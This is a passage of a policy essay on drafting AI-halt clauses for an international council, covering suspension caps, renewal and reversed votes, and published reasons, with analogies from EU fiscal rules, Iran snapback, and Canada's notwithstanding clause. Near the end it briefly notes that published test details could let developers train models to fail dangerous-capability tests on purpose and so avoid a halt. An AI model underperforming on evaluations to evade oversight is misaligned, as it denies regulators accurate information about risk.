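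An AI halt could also become more disruptive the longer a council postponed it. Suppose a developer sells access to a model during a suspension and gains a thousand business customers a month. Ending the suspension after three months would cut off three thousand new customers, and ending it after a year would cut off twelve thousand. If the developer had to refuse new customers until the halt was permanently lifted, reinstating the halt would cause roughly the same disruption whenever the suspension ended.

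The clause should also say that a suspension never covers anything done before the vote. Backdating did little damage when it meant paying doctors a few weeks late, but if an AI council could backdate a suspension, developers might keep training while a halt was in force and expect to be forgiven afterwards.

### Europe's suspended deficit rules

The EU's budget rules limit how much member states can borrow and spend. A *general escape clause* allows all of them to depart from the rules in a severe downturn, and the EU used it in spring 2020, when Covid-19 shut down much of the economy. Few people would object to that decision, but the suspension was difficult to end.

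In March 2021, the European Commission said it intended to keep the EU's fiscal rules suspended until 2023. Its main test for ending the suspension would be whether economic activity had returned to its late-2019 level, according to EU Reporter's *Relaxation of fiscal rules extended to start of 2023*. In May 2022, the Commission proposed continuing the suspension until the end of 2023, this time because of the uncertainty that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The European Fiscal Board, an advisory body, criticised this because it considered that the circumstances behind the original suspension no longer applied, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises continuation of freeze on Stability Pact into 2023*.

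The suspension went ahead anyway and lasted more than three and a half years. The European Fiscal Board (2023) later concluded that the Commission had in effect suspended the rules "although the conditions for applying the clause were no longer met". The invasion was a real shock that may have justified some relief, but the Commission used it to prolong a suspension that had begun for a different reason instead of making the case for a new one. An AI council should be able to extend a suspension only on the original ground. A new ground should require a new request and a new vote, and the days should still count towards the same cap.

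The EU has since rewritten the clause. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1263 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires the Council to set a one-year limit when it lets member states depart from their spending paths in a severe downturn. The Council therefore has to reconsider the suspension each year, but the limit does little to restrict the suspension's total length if the Council keeps renewing it.

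A separate *national escape clause* covers individual states in exceptional circumstances outside their control. On 8 July 2025, finance ministers used it to let fifteen states spend more on defence (Tidey, 2025). The exception runs from 2025 to 2028 and is capped at 1.5% of GDP a year. In September 2026, Italy became the nineteenth state to ask for it, and the Council agreed on 9 November (Bonini, 2026, *Difesa ed energia, anche il Consiglio approva la flessibilità di spesa*).

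The ceiling and the fixed end date are improvements on 2020, but the conditions look looser. A state's circumstances must have a "major impact" on its public finances, yet Spain qualified with a rise in defence spending of only about 0.1% of GDP between 2024 and 2025. Spain applied in April 2026 for an exception that began in 2025. In June 2026, the Commission also offered to widen the exception to cover some energy measures, including those that governments had taken since February, according to osna.fm's *EU Eases Fiscal Rules to Facilitate Green Transition and Energy Security Investments*. The overall ceiling stayed at 1.5%, but the wider scope gave governments more ways to reach it.

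Nobody yet knows whether the exception will end in 2028. Heimberger (2026), in *Europe’s Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, expects strong pressure for spending cuts when it does, especially to social protection. Nineteen of the EU's twenty-seven governments would then have a reason to want an extension at the same time. Similarly, if an AI council suspended halts for several developers until the same date, those developers' governments could vote together for an extension. Different end dates would make such an alliance harder to form, though not impossible.

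### Who answers for the total

A 90-day suspension is easy to defend. A member who votes for it can point to the end date and, if the danger turns out to be real, say that the council allowed only a brief exception. A 360-day suspension would be harder to defend, but the council may reach 360 days through four separate votes for 90 days.

Under the measure of responsibility that Bartling and Fischbacher proposed, splitting a suspension into several votes reduces the blame assigned to each vote. Suppose observers put the risk of a disaster at 5% before the first vote, and each 90-day period adds three percentage points. An engineer then removes a safeguard, and the disaster follows. A council that had approved all 360 days at once would have contributed 12 of the 95 points from 5% to 100%, or about 13% of the increase. If it had instead approved them in four votes, each vote would have contributed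 about 3%. If the membership changed between votes, some members could truthfully say that they had approved only a small part of the risk.

Refusing an extension, by contrast, puts all the blame on the members who vote no, because they will have stopped a run that was already going and had staff at work on it. Voting yes looks like leaving things as they are, so people will probably judge it more leniently if it goes wrong. Supporters of an extension can also point out that nothing bad has happened in the past 90 days. This is poor evidence if the danger lies in what people could do with the finished model, because nobody outside the company has used it yet.

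The total can then be nobody's responsibility. The European Fiscal Board raised a version of this problem in 2021, when it complained that governments and financial markets didn't know when or how the EU's fiscal rules would return. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board recommends streamlining use of EU fiscal rules escape clause* reports that the board wanted the EU to name the body responsible for starting, monitoring and ending the suspension.

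An AI council could go further and make members vote on the total length of the suspension at each renewal. For a third period, members would vote on a motion to approve a total of 270 days of suspension for the named model. The motion would list the computation used so far and every new ability that testers had found. The number of votes required could also rise from ten for the first period to eleven for the second and twelve for the third.

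Under banking law, if a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general generally has six months to report on why the bank failed and how well the regulator supervised it. For AI, a review that waited for a loss would come too late. Once a developer has used half its permitted time or computation, an independent reviewer should examine the whole series of decisions and publish the findings before the council can vote on another extension.

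## Decide what silence does: expiry dates, renewal votes and reversed votes

When a suspension reaches its end date and the council does nothing, the halt returns. Drafters can also put an expiry date on the halt itself or on the whole rule, in which case doing nothing helps the developer. Negotiators often call all three sunset clauses, so two governments that agree to "a sunset after one year" may mean opposite things.

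Suppose any renewal takes ten of the council's fifteen votes. Nine members want to renew and six don't, so the vote fails.

| What expires | What happens when the vote fails | Who gains from the deadlock | What the six members have achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The halt | The halt ends and training resumes | The halted developer | They have restarted a run that nine members wanted stopped |
| The override | The halt returns | Anyone the model might harm | They have stopped a run that nine members wanted to continue |
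| The whole rule | No later test result can stop a run | Every developer | They have abolished the protection for everyone |

An expiry date on the halt appeals to officials because training can resume without anyone having approved it, but it also means that a single failed renewal vote ends the halt. Suppose a halt lasts sixty days at a time, each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, and the developer needs two years to build adequate safeguards. The council would have to renew the halt twelve times, and the chance of all twelve renewals passing is 0.9¹², or about 28%.

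Officials are often reluctant to lift a needless halt, so there is still a case for making the council reconsider every halt. A compulsory vote every sixty days on whether to lift the halt would do this more safely than an expiry date, because the halt would continue if the vote failed.

An expiry date on the whole rule is easier to defend. A trigger that made sense in 2026 may be useless by 2031, and governments may be more willing to join an agreement they can reconsider. The drafter then has to decide what happens to halts in force on the last day. Without a provision that continues them, a developer halted in November could resume in January because the rule expired in December, even though its model was as dangerous as before. Overrides also need to end before the rule does. If a suspension runs until 15 January and the rule expires on 31 December, the halt can't take effect again when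 the suspension ends.

### Votes that work in reverse

In a *reversed vote*, a measure stands unless enough members reject it, whereas in an ordinary vote it fails unless enough members support it. An automatic halt with a supermajority override already works this way, because the trigger starts the halt and the council needs, say, ten votes to set it aside.

Whether members vote to start a halt or to stop one can matter more than their opinions. Suppose each of the council's fifteen members is equally likely to favour or oppose a halt, independently of the others. If starting the halt takes ten votes, the council will start it about 15% of the time. If the halt starts automatically and stopping it takes ten votes, it will continue about 85% of the time.

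Abstaining makes a halt less likely in an ordinary vote but helps keep it in place in a reversed vote. Governments that abstain to avoid taking sides will therefore end up supporting whichever outcome the drafter made the default.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The best-known reversed vote in international law comes from the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, included a mechanism called *snapback*. If a participant in the deal notified the Council that Iran had significantly broken its commitments, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* explains that negotiators chose this structure to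 prevent a veto by a permanent member.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. If the Western members had proposed new sanctions, either Russia or China could have blocked them alone. Under snapback, the Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a Russian veto would only have helped to end it. To keep the relief, Russia and China had to find nine votes, and even then any of the three Western permanent members could have vetoed the resolution.

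France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice in late August 2025. On 19 September, the resolution to continue the relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. South Korea, which had put the text forward as that month's Council president (Mishra, 2025), abstained. It said it wanted to encourage diplomacy, but the relief needed nine votes in favour to continue, so abstaining had the same effect as voting against.

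The first vote also left little room for compromise. The British representative warned that adopting the text would permanently end six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. Russia and China had meanwhile drafted a six-month extension to allow more time for talks. On 26 September, a resolution to extend the relief failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned that weekend.

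Snapback worked as designed, but some governments didn't accept the result. Russia said there were no legal, political or procedural reasons to use snapback, and Iran called the attempt baseless. The British representative replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant. On that reading, the United Kingdom could have restored the sanctions on its own by sending the notification and then vetoing any resolution to continue the relief. Five years earlier, most of the Council had rejected an American attempt to use snapback because the United States had already left the deal.

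These disputes matter because UN sanctions depend on governments to enforce them. An AI halt would have the same weakness, since the country where the data centre is would probably have to make the developer stop. If that country believed the notification was invalid, it could let the run continue and say it was obeying the treaty.

An AI council could use snapback to end a suspension early. For example, the testers or any four members could give notice that the model had shown a new dangerous ability, and the halt would return unless ten members voted to continue the suspension. Training should stop when the notice arrives, not thirty days later, because the largest known data centre could repeat the largest known training run in about seventeen days. The council could have ten days from the notice to vote. The clause should also name an independent panel to decide whether a notice is valid,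 and keep the run stopped while the panel decides.

If an AI council uses a reversed vote, people may blame the council for the outcome even if its members expect them to blame the procedure. Sanctions on Iran returned after three governments alleged that it had broken its commitments and the Security Council failed to continue the relief. JURIST reported that the Council itself had determined that Iran had broken its commitments and had then reimposed the sanctions.

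### The fines that Europe never imposed

Reversed voting gives a great deal of power to whoever makes the proposal. The EU learned this when it tried to make its fines for excessive government deficits more credible.

Under the original rules, a penalty recommended by the European Commission needed approval from finance ministers by a *qualified majority*, which takes considerably more than half of the votes. Approving a penalty meant punishing colleagues whose support the ministers might soon need themselves. Germany wanted automatic penalties, but governments settled on reversed voting, under which the Commission's penalty would stand unless a qualified majority of ministers opposed it.

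An article on VoxEU argued that this would "give teeth" to the rules, because a qualified majority is always difficult to assemble and the default would therefore usually stand. Seng and Biesenbender (2012) also expected the change to make it easier for the Commission to punish governments that broke the rules.

The main test came in July 2016, when ministers unanimously found that Spain and Portugal had failed to take effective action on their deficits. The Commission then had twenty days to propose a fine. The standard amount was 0.2% of GDP, or about €2.16 billion for Spain, according to the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Implementing Decision imposing a fine on Spain* (2016).

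The Commission could reduce or cancel the fine because of exceptional economic circumstances, which the rules defined as a severe downturn or an unusual event outside the government's control. It found neither in Spain, where the economy had grown by 3.2% in 2015. But it could also cancel the fine after a "reasoned request" from the government, and the rules didn't define what counted as a good enough reason.

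Spain sent its request the day after the ministers' decision. The Commission disagreed with much of it. Spain blamed low inflation for its deficit, but the Commission concluded that unexpectedly strong growth had largely offset the effect. It also calculated that Spain had made no cumulative effort to reduce its underlying deficit between 2013 and 2015, although ministers had recommended an effort worth 3% of GDP. The Commission still proposed cancelling the entire fine, citing Spain's earlier reforms, difficult economic conditions and the government's new promises.

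Ministers could have restored the fine only with a qualified majority against the Commission, as the Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016) explains. This voting rule, which was supposed to protect fines, therefore protected the Commission's proposals to cancel them. On 8 August, ministers decided not to reverse the proposals for either country, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016).

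This may have been sensible economic policy, since paying the fine would have increased Spain's deficit and unemployment there had peaked at 26% during the period. But it did little for the credibility of the threat. Auf dem Brinke (2016) notes in *The excessive deficit procedure has never led to a fine* that no country had paid a deficit fine at the time. The Commission could have pushed the fines through but chose not to. Gros (2016) points out in *The second death of the Stability Pact* that a fine it proposed would have been final unless a two-thirds majority of ministers voted against it.

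Seikel (2016) argues that reversed voting gave the Commission more discretion at the expense of member states. Sacher (2021), in *Avoiding the Inappropriate*, also notes that the Commission formally gained power when the rules became stricter. A government that wanted to avoid a fine now had a strong reason to lobby the Commission first, because ministers would struggle to overturn the Commission's proposal.

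An AI treaty would have this problem if a technical body had to propose each halt. Under pressure from a large member state, the body could propose a halt of one day, and anyone who wanted a longer one would need ten votes. The trigger should therefore start a halt of fixed scope without a proposal. If an official can shorten or narrow the halt, the treaty should list and define every permitted ground, because a vague one such as a "reasoned request" can make the strict ones irrelevant.

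### Voting against something that happens anyway

The US Congress used a reversed vote in 2011 to deal with a problem of blame. Federal law limits how much the government can borrow. Members of Congress dislike voting to raise the limit, but refusing could lead the government to default on its debts.

The Budget Control Act, which also created the sequester, let the president raise the debt limit in stages. Congress could stop an increase by passing a resolution of disapproval, but the president could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In January 2012, the House voted 239 to 176 to disapprove a $1.2 trillion increase. The Senate declined to take up the resolution, and the increase took effect.

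The procedure let members go on record against more debt without causing a default. This is a little dishonest, because voters can't tell which members really wanted to stop the increase. But the procedure removed a reason for members to block an increase that many of them thought necessary.

A halt could benefit from the same arrangement. Suppose a minister privately thinks a halt is justified, but a large developer at home is demanding an override. If an override needs ten votes and only six members support it, the minister can vote for it and tell the developer the council refused, and the halt stays in place. Without that option, the minister might have demanded a weaker rule or left the agreement.

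Voting for show becomes dangerous when the vote is close. If six members sincerely want the override and four others vote for it to please their developers, it passes even though most of the council thinks it is a bad idea. The 2011 procedure was much safer because a protest vote would have needed two thirds of both chambers to do any damage. An AI council could first hold a non-binding vote, in which ministers can show support for the developer, and then a binding vote a few days later. Those who voted for show would at least know how many others had done so before the binding vote.

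Reversing the vote on overrides would have the opposite effect, so an override should always need votes in favour. If a director could grant an override that stood unless ten members rejected it, the run could go ahead even if nine of the fifteen members voted against it. Those nine would be on record as opposing it, and the other six could say that they had merely failed to object.

### Emergencies that presidents renew

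Renewal does little to limit a power when the person who uses it also decides whether to renew it. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency can use special powers under many other laws. The emergency ends after a year unless the president notifies Congress that it will continue. Presidents of both parties have renewed the Iran emergency every year since President Carter declared it in November 1979.

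The act originally let Congress end an emergency by majority vote in both chambers, without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in an immigration case, that Congress couldn't overturn executive decisions this way. Congress changed the act in 1985 so that ending an emergency takes a resolution that the president can veto. Presidents kept their emergency powers, but a simple majority in Congress could no longer end an emergency over the president's objection.

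The difference mattered in 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it and the Senate agreed, 59 to 41, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two thirds, so the emergency continued even though majorities in both chambers had voted against it.

The president can also concede. In April 2023, President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency, although his administration had opposed it and planned to end the emergency a month later. Because that emergency was nearly over, the case is weak evidence of whether Congress could end one that a president wants to keep.

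An AI treaty could repeat this mistake if its director could grant a suspension and then extend it by sending a notice. The suspension would then continue past its expiry date unless the council voted to stop it. Each extension should need a positive vote from the council, as the original suspension did.

In light of the 1983 ruling, the clause should also state that the power to override lapses if the check on it does. Drafters often write the two as separate provisions, and a court or tribunal may later strike down the check. With this wording, governments that want to keep the power would have to negotiate a new check first.

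### Canada's five-year override

Canada has one of the longest records of an override that expires, dating from 1982, when the Charter of Rights and Freedoms became part of its constitution. Section 33 of the Charter, the *notwithstanding clause*, lets the federal Parliament or a provincial legislature pass a law that operates despite certain Charter rights, including freedom of religion and expression. *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter* (Brosseau and Dodsworth, 2024) explains that each use expires after five years at most, but that the legislature can re-enact it for another five as often as it likes. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau insisted on the expiry date before he would let the clause cover fundamental freedoms.

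Five years is also normally the longest that a Canadian legislature can go without an election, and the clause can't be used to override the right to vote. Voters therefore get a chance to remove a government before it can renew an override. The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg expected this to force legislatures to reconsider each use, often after a change of government. He and several politicians who negotiated the clause thought legislatures would rarely use it.

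Quebec proved them wrong almost immediately. It was the only province that had rejected the constitutional agreement, and it protested by adding the clause to every law already in force and to every bill before its legislature between 1982 and 1985. Nobody had to argue that a particular law needed an override. A government that resented an AI treaty could do much the same by requesting a suspension for every run in its territory. To prevent this, the council should consider each model separately and refuse requests made before a trigger has occurred.

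The expiry date seems to have affected Quebec's law on shop signs. In 1988, the Supreme Court ruled that the province couldn't ban languages other than French on commercial signs. Quebec used the clause to keep the ban for outdoor signs. When the override reached its five-year limit in 1993, the province let it lapse and passed a new law that didn't use the clause and allowed other languages as long as French was "markedly predominant".

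This is the most encouraging case for expiry dates, though it is only one case. The date meant that keeping the ban would take another vote on a bitterly controversial subject, even though it didn't persuade anyone that the ban was wrong. Quebec could also adopt a compromise that the Court had suggested was acceptable. An AI council is more likely to let an override lapse if the developer has a similar compromise available, such as running the model with stronger safeguards.

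Governments have used the clause more often in recent years. Policy Options counts twelve uses since 2018, on subjects that include strikes and the treatment of transgender young people. The count is slightly too high because it includes a bill to shrink Toronto's city council that never got past second reading. Public pressure has sometimes ended an override quickly. In 2022 Ontario used the clause to end a school strike, then repealed the law soon afterwards, years before the override would have expired.

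Quebec's Bill 21 has lasted longer. The 2019 law bars some public employees, including teachers, from wearing religious symbols at work. Quebec included the clause from the start, before any court had ruled against the law, and renewed the override for another five years in 2024. An election took place in between, as the system intends, but it returned the party that had passed the law.

On 27 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada largely upheld Bill 21 in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). Six of the seven judges held that Quebec had used the clause validly. All seven objected to one provision as it applied to members of Quebec's legislature, because it infringed democratic rights that the clause can't override. CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) reports that the Court also accepted the use of the clause before any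 court had ruled against the law.

The federal government had argued that the clause was temporary and couldn't suspend rights indefinitely. But *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding* (Hartery, 2026) reports that a majority largely rejected the parties' proposed limits. If a treaty allows renewal without stating a maximum, drafters probably shouldn't expect a court to supply one.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling lets a court declare that a law violates rights while the override keeps it in force. *SCC rules Quebec's Bill 21 is valid, legislatures face few limits* (Mach, 2026) reports that the Court confirmed this power. Hartery considers the answer unclear, because three judges rejected such declarations and some of those who seemed to accept them didn't have to decide the question. Nine judges of the Court will hear a Saskatchewan case on the issue in March 2027. An AI treaty could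 avoid a similar dispute by stating that testers may, during an override, publish a finding that a model is still dangerous.

The vote is the weakest part of the Canadian design. Some negotiators in 1981 wanted to require a supermajority of at least 60%, but the final clause requires only an ordinary majority, which a government usually has. A renewal vote is a better test if different people vote on it than approved the override. If some seats on an AI council rotate each January, the council could schedule renewals for February, when new members would have less need to defend the original decision. This schedule would suit deployed models better than training runs, which may finish before any seats rotate.

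### An AI agreement that ends after five years

Finke applies an expiry date to a whole AI agreement. The agreement would limit the computing power that developers can use for training and would end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose *relaxation conditions*, under which the limit could safely rise. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

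The plan postpones the hardest question, which is what conditions must be met before the limits are relaxed, because nobody can yet specify what would make advanced AI safe enough. Finke compares it to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments committed to research before they agreed on cuts. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, so Finke would apply the limits from the first day and postpone only the conditions. Members would have to approve these, which is meant to stop the new organisation from setting them too loosely or too strictly.

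The problem with this default is that the limit disappears if the members agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, even if everyone accepts that AI is still dangerous. Finke assumes that there are thirty-three members, China and the NATO countries. If each had a 98% chance of agreeing to an extension and they decided independently, all thirty-three would agree only about 51% of the time. At 95% each, the figure falls to 18%. These figures are only illustrative because governments would influence one another. Still, a single government that wanted the limit to end could wait for the deadline and refuse to sign. Finke suggests that agreement among a smaller group of members could be enough if unanimity looks too unlikely.

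Finke also warns that developers confident the agreement won't be renewed could use the remaining time to prepare for a burst of development. A limit on training runs doesn't stop a company from buying chips or building data centres. Finke cites data showing that the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. A developer could therefore wait until the last year, see how the negotiations were going, and still be ready on the day the limit ended.

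Suppose building a data centre early costs a developer $2 billion in interest and idle equipment, while having it ready on the day the agreement expires is worth $10 billion. Building early pays if the chance of expiry is above 20%. Once the data centre exists, the developer loses more if the members renew the agreement, so it will lobby harder against renewal. If this makes expiry more likely, other developers will start building too. Finke expects the end date to become a focus for anyone who wants to influence the members' decision.

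The agreement could restrict construction as well as training, but Finke points out that this would make it harder to enforce. Holding the renewal vote earlier doesn't solve the problem either. If the vote fails two years before the agreement ends, developers can spend those two years preparing, knowing for certain that it will end. A late vote leaves them uncertain but allows no time to repair a failed negotiation. The United States and Russia extended New START, their last major nuclear arms treaty, only two days before it was due to end in February 2021. The treaty could be extended by at most five years, and it has now expired.

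Making continuation the default would help more, because a developer that expects the limit to stay has little reason to build early. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons did something close to this. After an initial term of twenty-five years, its members had to hold a conference to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Ending it then wasn't an option. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

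Some governments would refuse to join an AI agreement on those terms because the limit might never end. A compromise would be to let the limit rise gradually if renewal failed, instead of disappearing overnight. Finke already imagines relaxing the limit in steps once the conditions are met. If a limit of 10²⁴ operations tripled every year after a failed vote, it would take almost six years to reach the size of the largest training run known today. With better algorithms, developers could match the results of that run in about three years, but a company that had built a huge data centre to use on the first day after the vote would still have to leave most of it idle or use it for something else.

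## Require published reasons and decide who reviews them

A council can approve a suspension and renew it several times without ever explaining why. A reason-giving duty prevents this, but its effect depends on how much the clause demands. Suppose a model has solved its tenth hacking task and the council votes to let training continue for 90 days. The clause could require one of the following:

- *A bare statement*: the council publishes a sentence such as "Continued training is in the common interest of the members."
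- *Specified findings*: the council must state that particular things are true, for example that a second test contradicted the first and that no safer option would meet the same need.
- *Findings that a reviewer can reject*: the council makes the same findings, and a court or panel can cancel the override if the evidence doesn't support them.

The drafter also has to settle when the reasons are due, who signs them and what may stay secret.

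### When any explanation will do

Britain's *comply or explain* rule for listed companies is much like requiring only a bare statement of reasons. A company can depart from the corporate governance code, for instance by letting one person be both chair and chief executive, if it explains why. Shareholders are supposed to react if the explanation is poor.

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud studied 245 British companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance with the code rose, but companies that departed from it often gave standard explanations that told shareholders very little. RiskMetrics, which examined the practice across the EU for the European Commission in 2009, found that more than 60% of departures lacked an adequate explanation. Having to explain may still have put some companies off departing from the code, though investors were also pressing them to comply.

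An AI council would probably explain its decisions less well than companies do, because people whom a dangerous model might harm can't respond to a poor explanation by selling their shares, as shareholders can. After the first few overrides, the council's staff would reuse the same explanation.

Drafters can make it harder to reuse stock reasons by requiring facts specific to each case, such as the test scores, the computation the developer may use, and the safer option the council rejected. Reasons are inadequate if the same text could justify an override for a different model.

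### Findings that one official can bypass

American wildlife law requires specified findings but also provides a way around them. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies may not approve a project that is likely to jeopardise a protected species or destroy its critical habitat. In 1978, after protections for a small fish, the snail darter, had halted construction of the Tellico Dam, Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the "God Squad", which can exempt projects from this ban.

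The Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains that the committee normally consists of six senior federal officials and one person from each affected state. An exemption requires at least five votes, cast in person. The members must find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action and serve the public interest, and that it matters regionally or nationally. They must also find that nobody irreversibly committed resources while the agencies were still studying the project's effects.

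An AI clause could include the same ban on irreversible commitments. Without it, a developer could sign contracts for a halted model and then argue that keeping the halt would waste the money already committed.

But the committee "shall grant an exemption" if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. The act doesn't define national security or specify what the finding must contain. Nobody obtained an exemption on this ground until 2026.

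On 13 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the committee a finding on oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. His main concern was lawsuits over the government's scientific opinion on drilling and wildlife. If a court cancelled the opinion, the industry would lose its legal protection when it accidentally harmed protected animals. Hegseth wrote that litigation was already "beginning to chill oil and gas development", according to E&E News' *Trump officials focus on litigation in endangered species exemption*. The override was therefore partly a way to stop courts from enforcing the rule. A complaint published by Earthjustice, an environmental law group, responds that Gulf production was at record levels with the wildlife protections in place.

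The six federal officials met on 31 March and unanimously approved the exemption, the first of any kind in more than thirty years. Most believed the Secretary's finding left them no discretion to refuse. Their order, in the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), concluded that the usual application process and standards didn't apply.

The exemption would probably have failed under the usual standards. The scientific opinion had found that drilling was likely to jeopardise the Rice's whale because ships might hit the animals, but it had also identified developing collision-avoidance technology as an alternative. The order kept the protective measures already in the agencies' documents, but it has no end date and lasts as long as the drilling programme does.

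This arrangement also obscures who is responsible. The six officials signed the order but could say that the law compelled them, while the Secretary could say that the committee had granted the exemption. In an AI treaty, a similar provision would let one government override a halt without a vote, and any government with a leading developer could probably describe that developer's work as vital to its security. National security can be a permitted ground for an override, but the council should still have to make the other findings and be free to vote no.

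### Ask for reasons before members commit themselves

Having to justify a decision can make people think harder or just make them better at defending what they already believed. In a research review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that people are most likely to examine their own reasoning if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it. It also helps if they don't know what their audience thinks, and if that audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares how they reached the decision and has a legitimate reason to ask. Under other conditions, accountability may have no effect or make biases worse.

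In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, participants gave their views on controversial political issues, and some expected to justify them to a liberal, a conservative or a person whose politics they didn't know. Those who knew the listener's politics moved towards the listener's position. Those who didn't know considered more sides of the issue if they hadn't yet stated a view. Participants who had already done so mostly thought of more arguments for their own side.

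Similar problems appear outside laboratory studies of students. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from several agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) also notes research linking accountability to wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

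A council that votes first and has its lawyers write the reasons afterwards encourages defensive reasoning. Council members should know before they see the test results that they will have to explain their votes. Each member's technical adviser could file a short assessment before the members confer, and the council could publish these assessments with the result of the vote, leaving out anything secret.

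The reviewers' views should also be hard to predict. The treaty could set up a pool of thirty qualified reviewers and have five drawn by lot after the advisers file their assessments, so that nobody could tailor an assessment to a particular reviewer. This will help less with ministers, who know what their own governments want. The stakes in these experiments were also tiny compared with those of an AI halt, so the procedure is a sensible but unproven precaution.

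When a halt cuts off a hospital's access to an AI system, waiting for published reasons may do too much harm. The council could instead restore access at once and publish its reasons within 72 hours, with access ending automatically if it missed the deadline. A training run can stay halted until the reasons are published. American bank regulators have produced written recommendations over a weekend, so it is reasonable to expect an AI council to explain its decision within days.

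### The €60 billion that Germany failed to explain

Germany's constitution contains a *debt brake*, which limits the federal government's borrowing to 0.35% of GDP, adjusted for the state of the economy. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, can exceed the limit in a natural disaster or unusual emergency that is beyond the government's control and substantially harms public finances. To do so, it needs a majority of all its members and a repayment plan. A governing coalition usually has that majority, so how well the limit constrains borrowing depends largely on whether the coalition has to give good reasons for exceeding it.

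The Bundestag first declared such an emergency on 25 March 2020, because of Covid-19, and authorised about €218 billion of borrowing for that year. For 2021 it authorised about €240 billion, including €60 billion added in April. The government hadn't needed the extra €60 billion by the end of the year. In January 2022, the Bundestag voted to move the unused permission to borrow into a climate fund for use in later years, and backdated the change to the start of 2021. The government argued that investment in climate protection and digital technology would help the economy recover from the pandemic.

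A quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to review a law. The challenge needed 184 of the 736 members, and 197 opposition members signed it. The court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* declared the transfer void, and the fund shrank by €60 billion.

According to the court's press release, *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void*, there were three grounds for the ruling, each sufficient on its own to invalidate the transfer. The Bundestag had not adequately shown how the spending was connected to the emergency. It had also let the government save one year's emergency borrowing for later years, and it had passed the 2021 budget change after 2021 was over. Because of these other two grounds, better reasons alone would not have saved the transfer.

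The judges decided for themselves whether an emergency existed, and readily accepted that one did. They reviewed the connection between the emergency and the borrowing less strictly, asking only whether parliament's assessment was "plausible and tenable", not whether the borrowing was necessary or whether higher taxes would have been better.

The government failed even this lenient test because its explanation left out basic facts: what the climate fund had done with an earlier allocation of pandemic money, whether that had worked, and why the €60 billion had gone unused. The fund and its programmes also predated the pandemic, which made them harder to present as a response to it. Waldhoff's *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom* notes, however, that this was the court's first authoritative interpretation of the debt brake. The government therefore had little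 guidance on how much explanation to provide.

Drafters should copy the court's rule for repeated use. The longer an emergency lasts and the more often parliament relies on it, the more detailed parliament's reasons must be, and parliament must also assess whether its earlier measures worked. An AI council might have to explain only why it doubts the test for a first suspension, but for a third it should also have to report what the developer did during the previous 180 days. If the developer had promised a security upgrade by day 60 and still hadn't finished it, the council would have to explain why another 90 days would help.

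The judgment also forbids using emergency borrowing to fund general policies merely because the suspension offers a good opportunity. This supports limiting what a developer may do during a suspension to what the stated reason requires.

The court couldn't make Germany return to its normal borrowing limit, though. Near the end of 2023, the Bundestag declared an emergency for that year, the fourth year in a row. In March 2025, two-thirds majorities in both chambers amended the constitution but left the emergency exception unchanged. Defence and certain security spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards the limit, and the German states, which previously had to balance their budgets, can together borrow up to 0.35% of GDP. The amendment also allowed a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects, including €100 billion for the climate fund that had lost €60 billion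 in court.

The amendment had several causes, above all the wish to rearm. Still, it suggests that if reviewers of AI overrides were strict, governments that couldn't justify an exception might change the rule instead. Changing the rule takes more votes and is more honest than giving a weak excuse, but it also loosens the limit for every developer.

### What the council can keep secret

The full evidence for an override may be dangerous to publish. If a model solved ten hacking tasks, the record might contain ten working attacks. It might also describe the developer's training methods, or reveal enough about the test for other developers to train their models to fail it on purpose and avoid a halt.

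But a council can leave all of this out and still name the model, the test and the score, and state the ground for the override, its limits and how each member voted. Such a summary for the unexplained suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 could have described the government's concern without teaching anyone how to get past the safeguards.

The table compares three ways of handling the evidence.

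| Method | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
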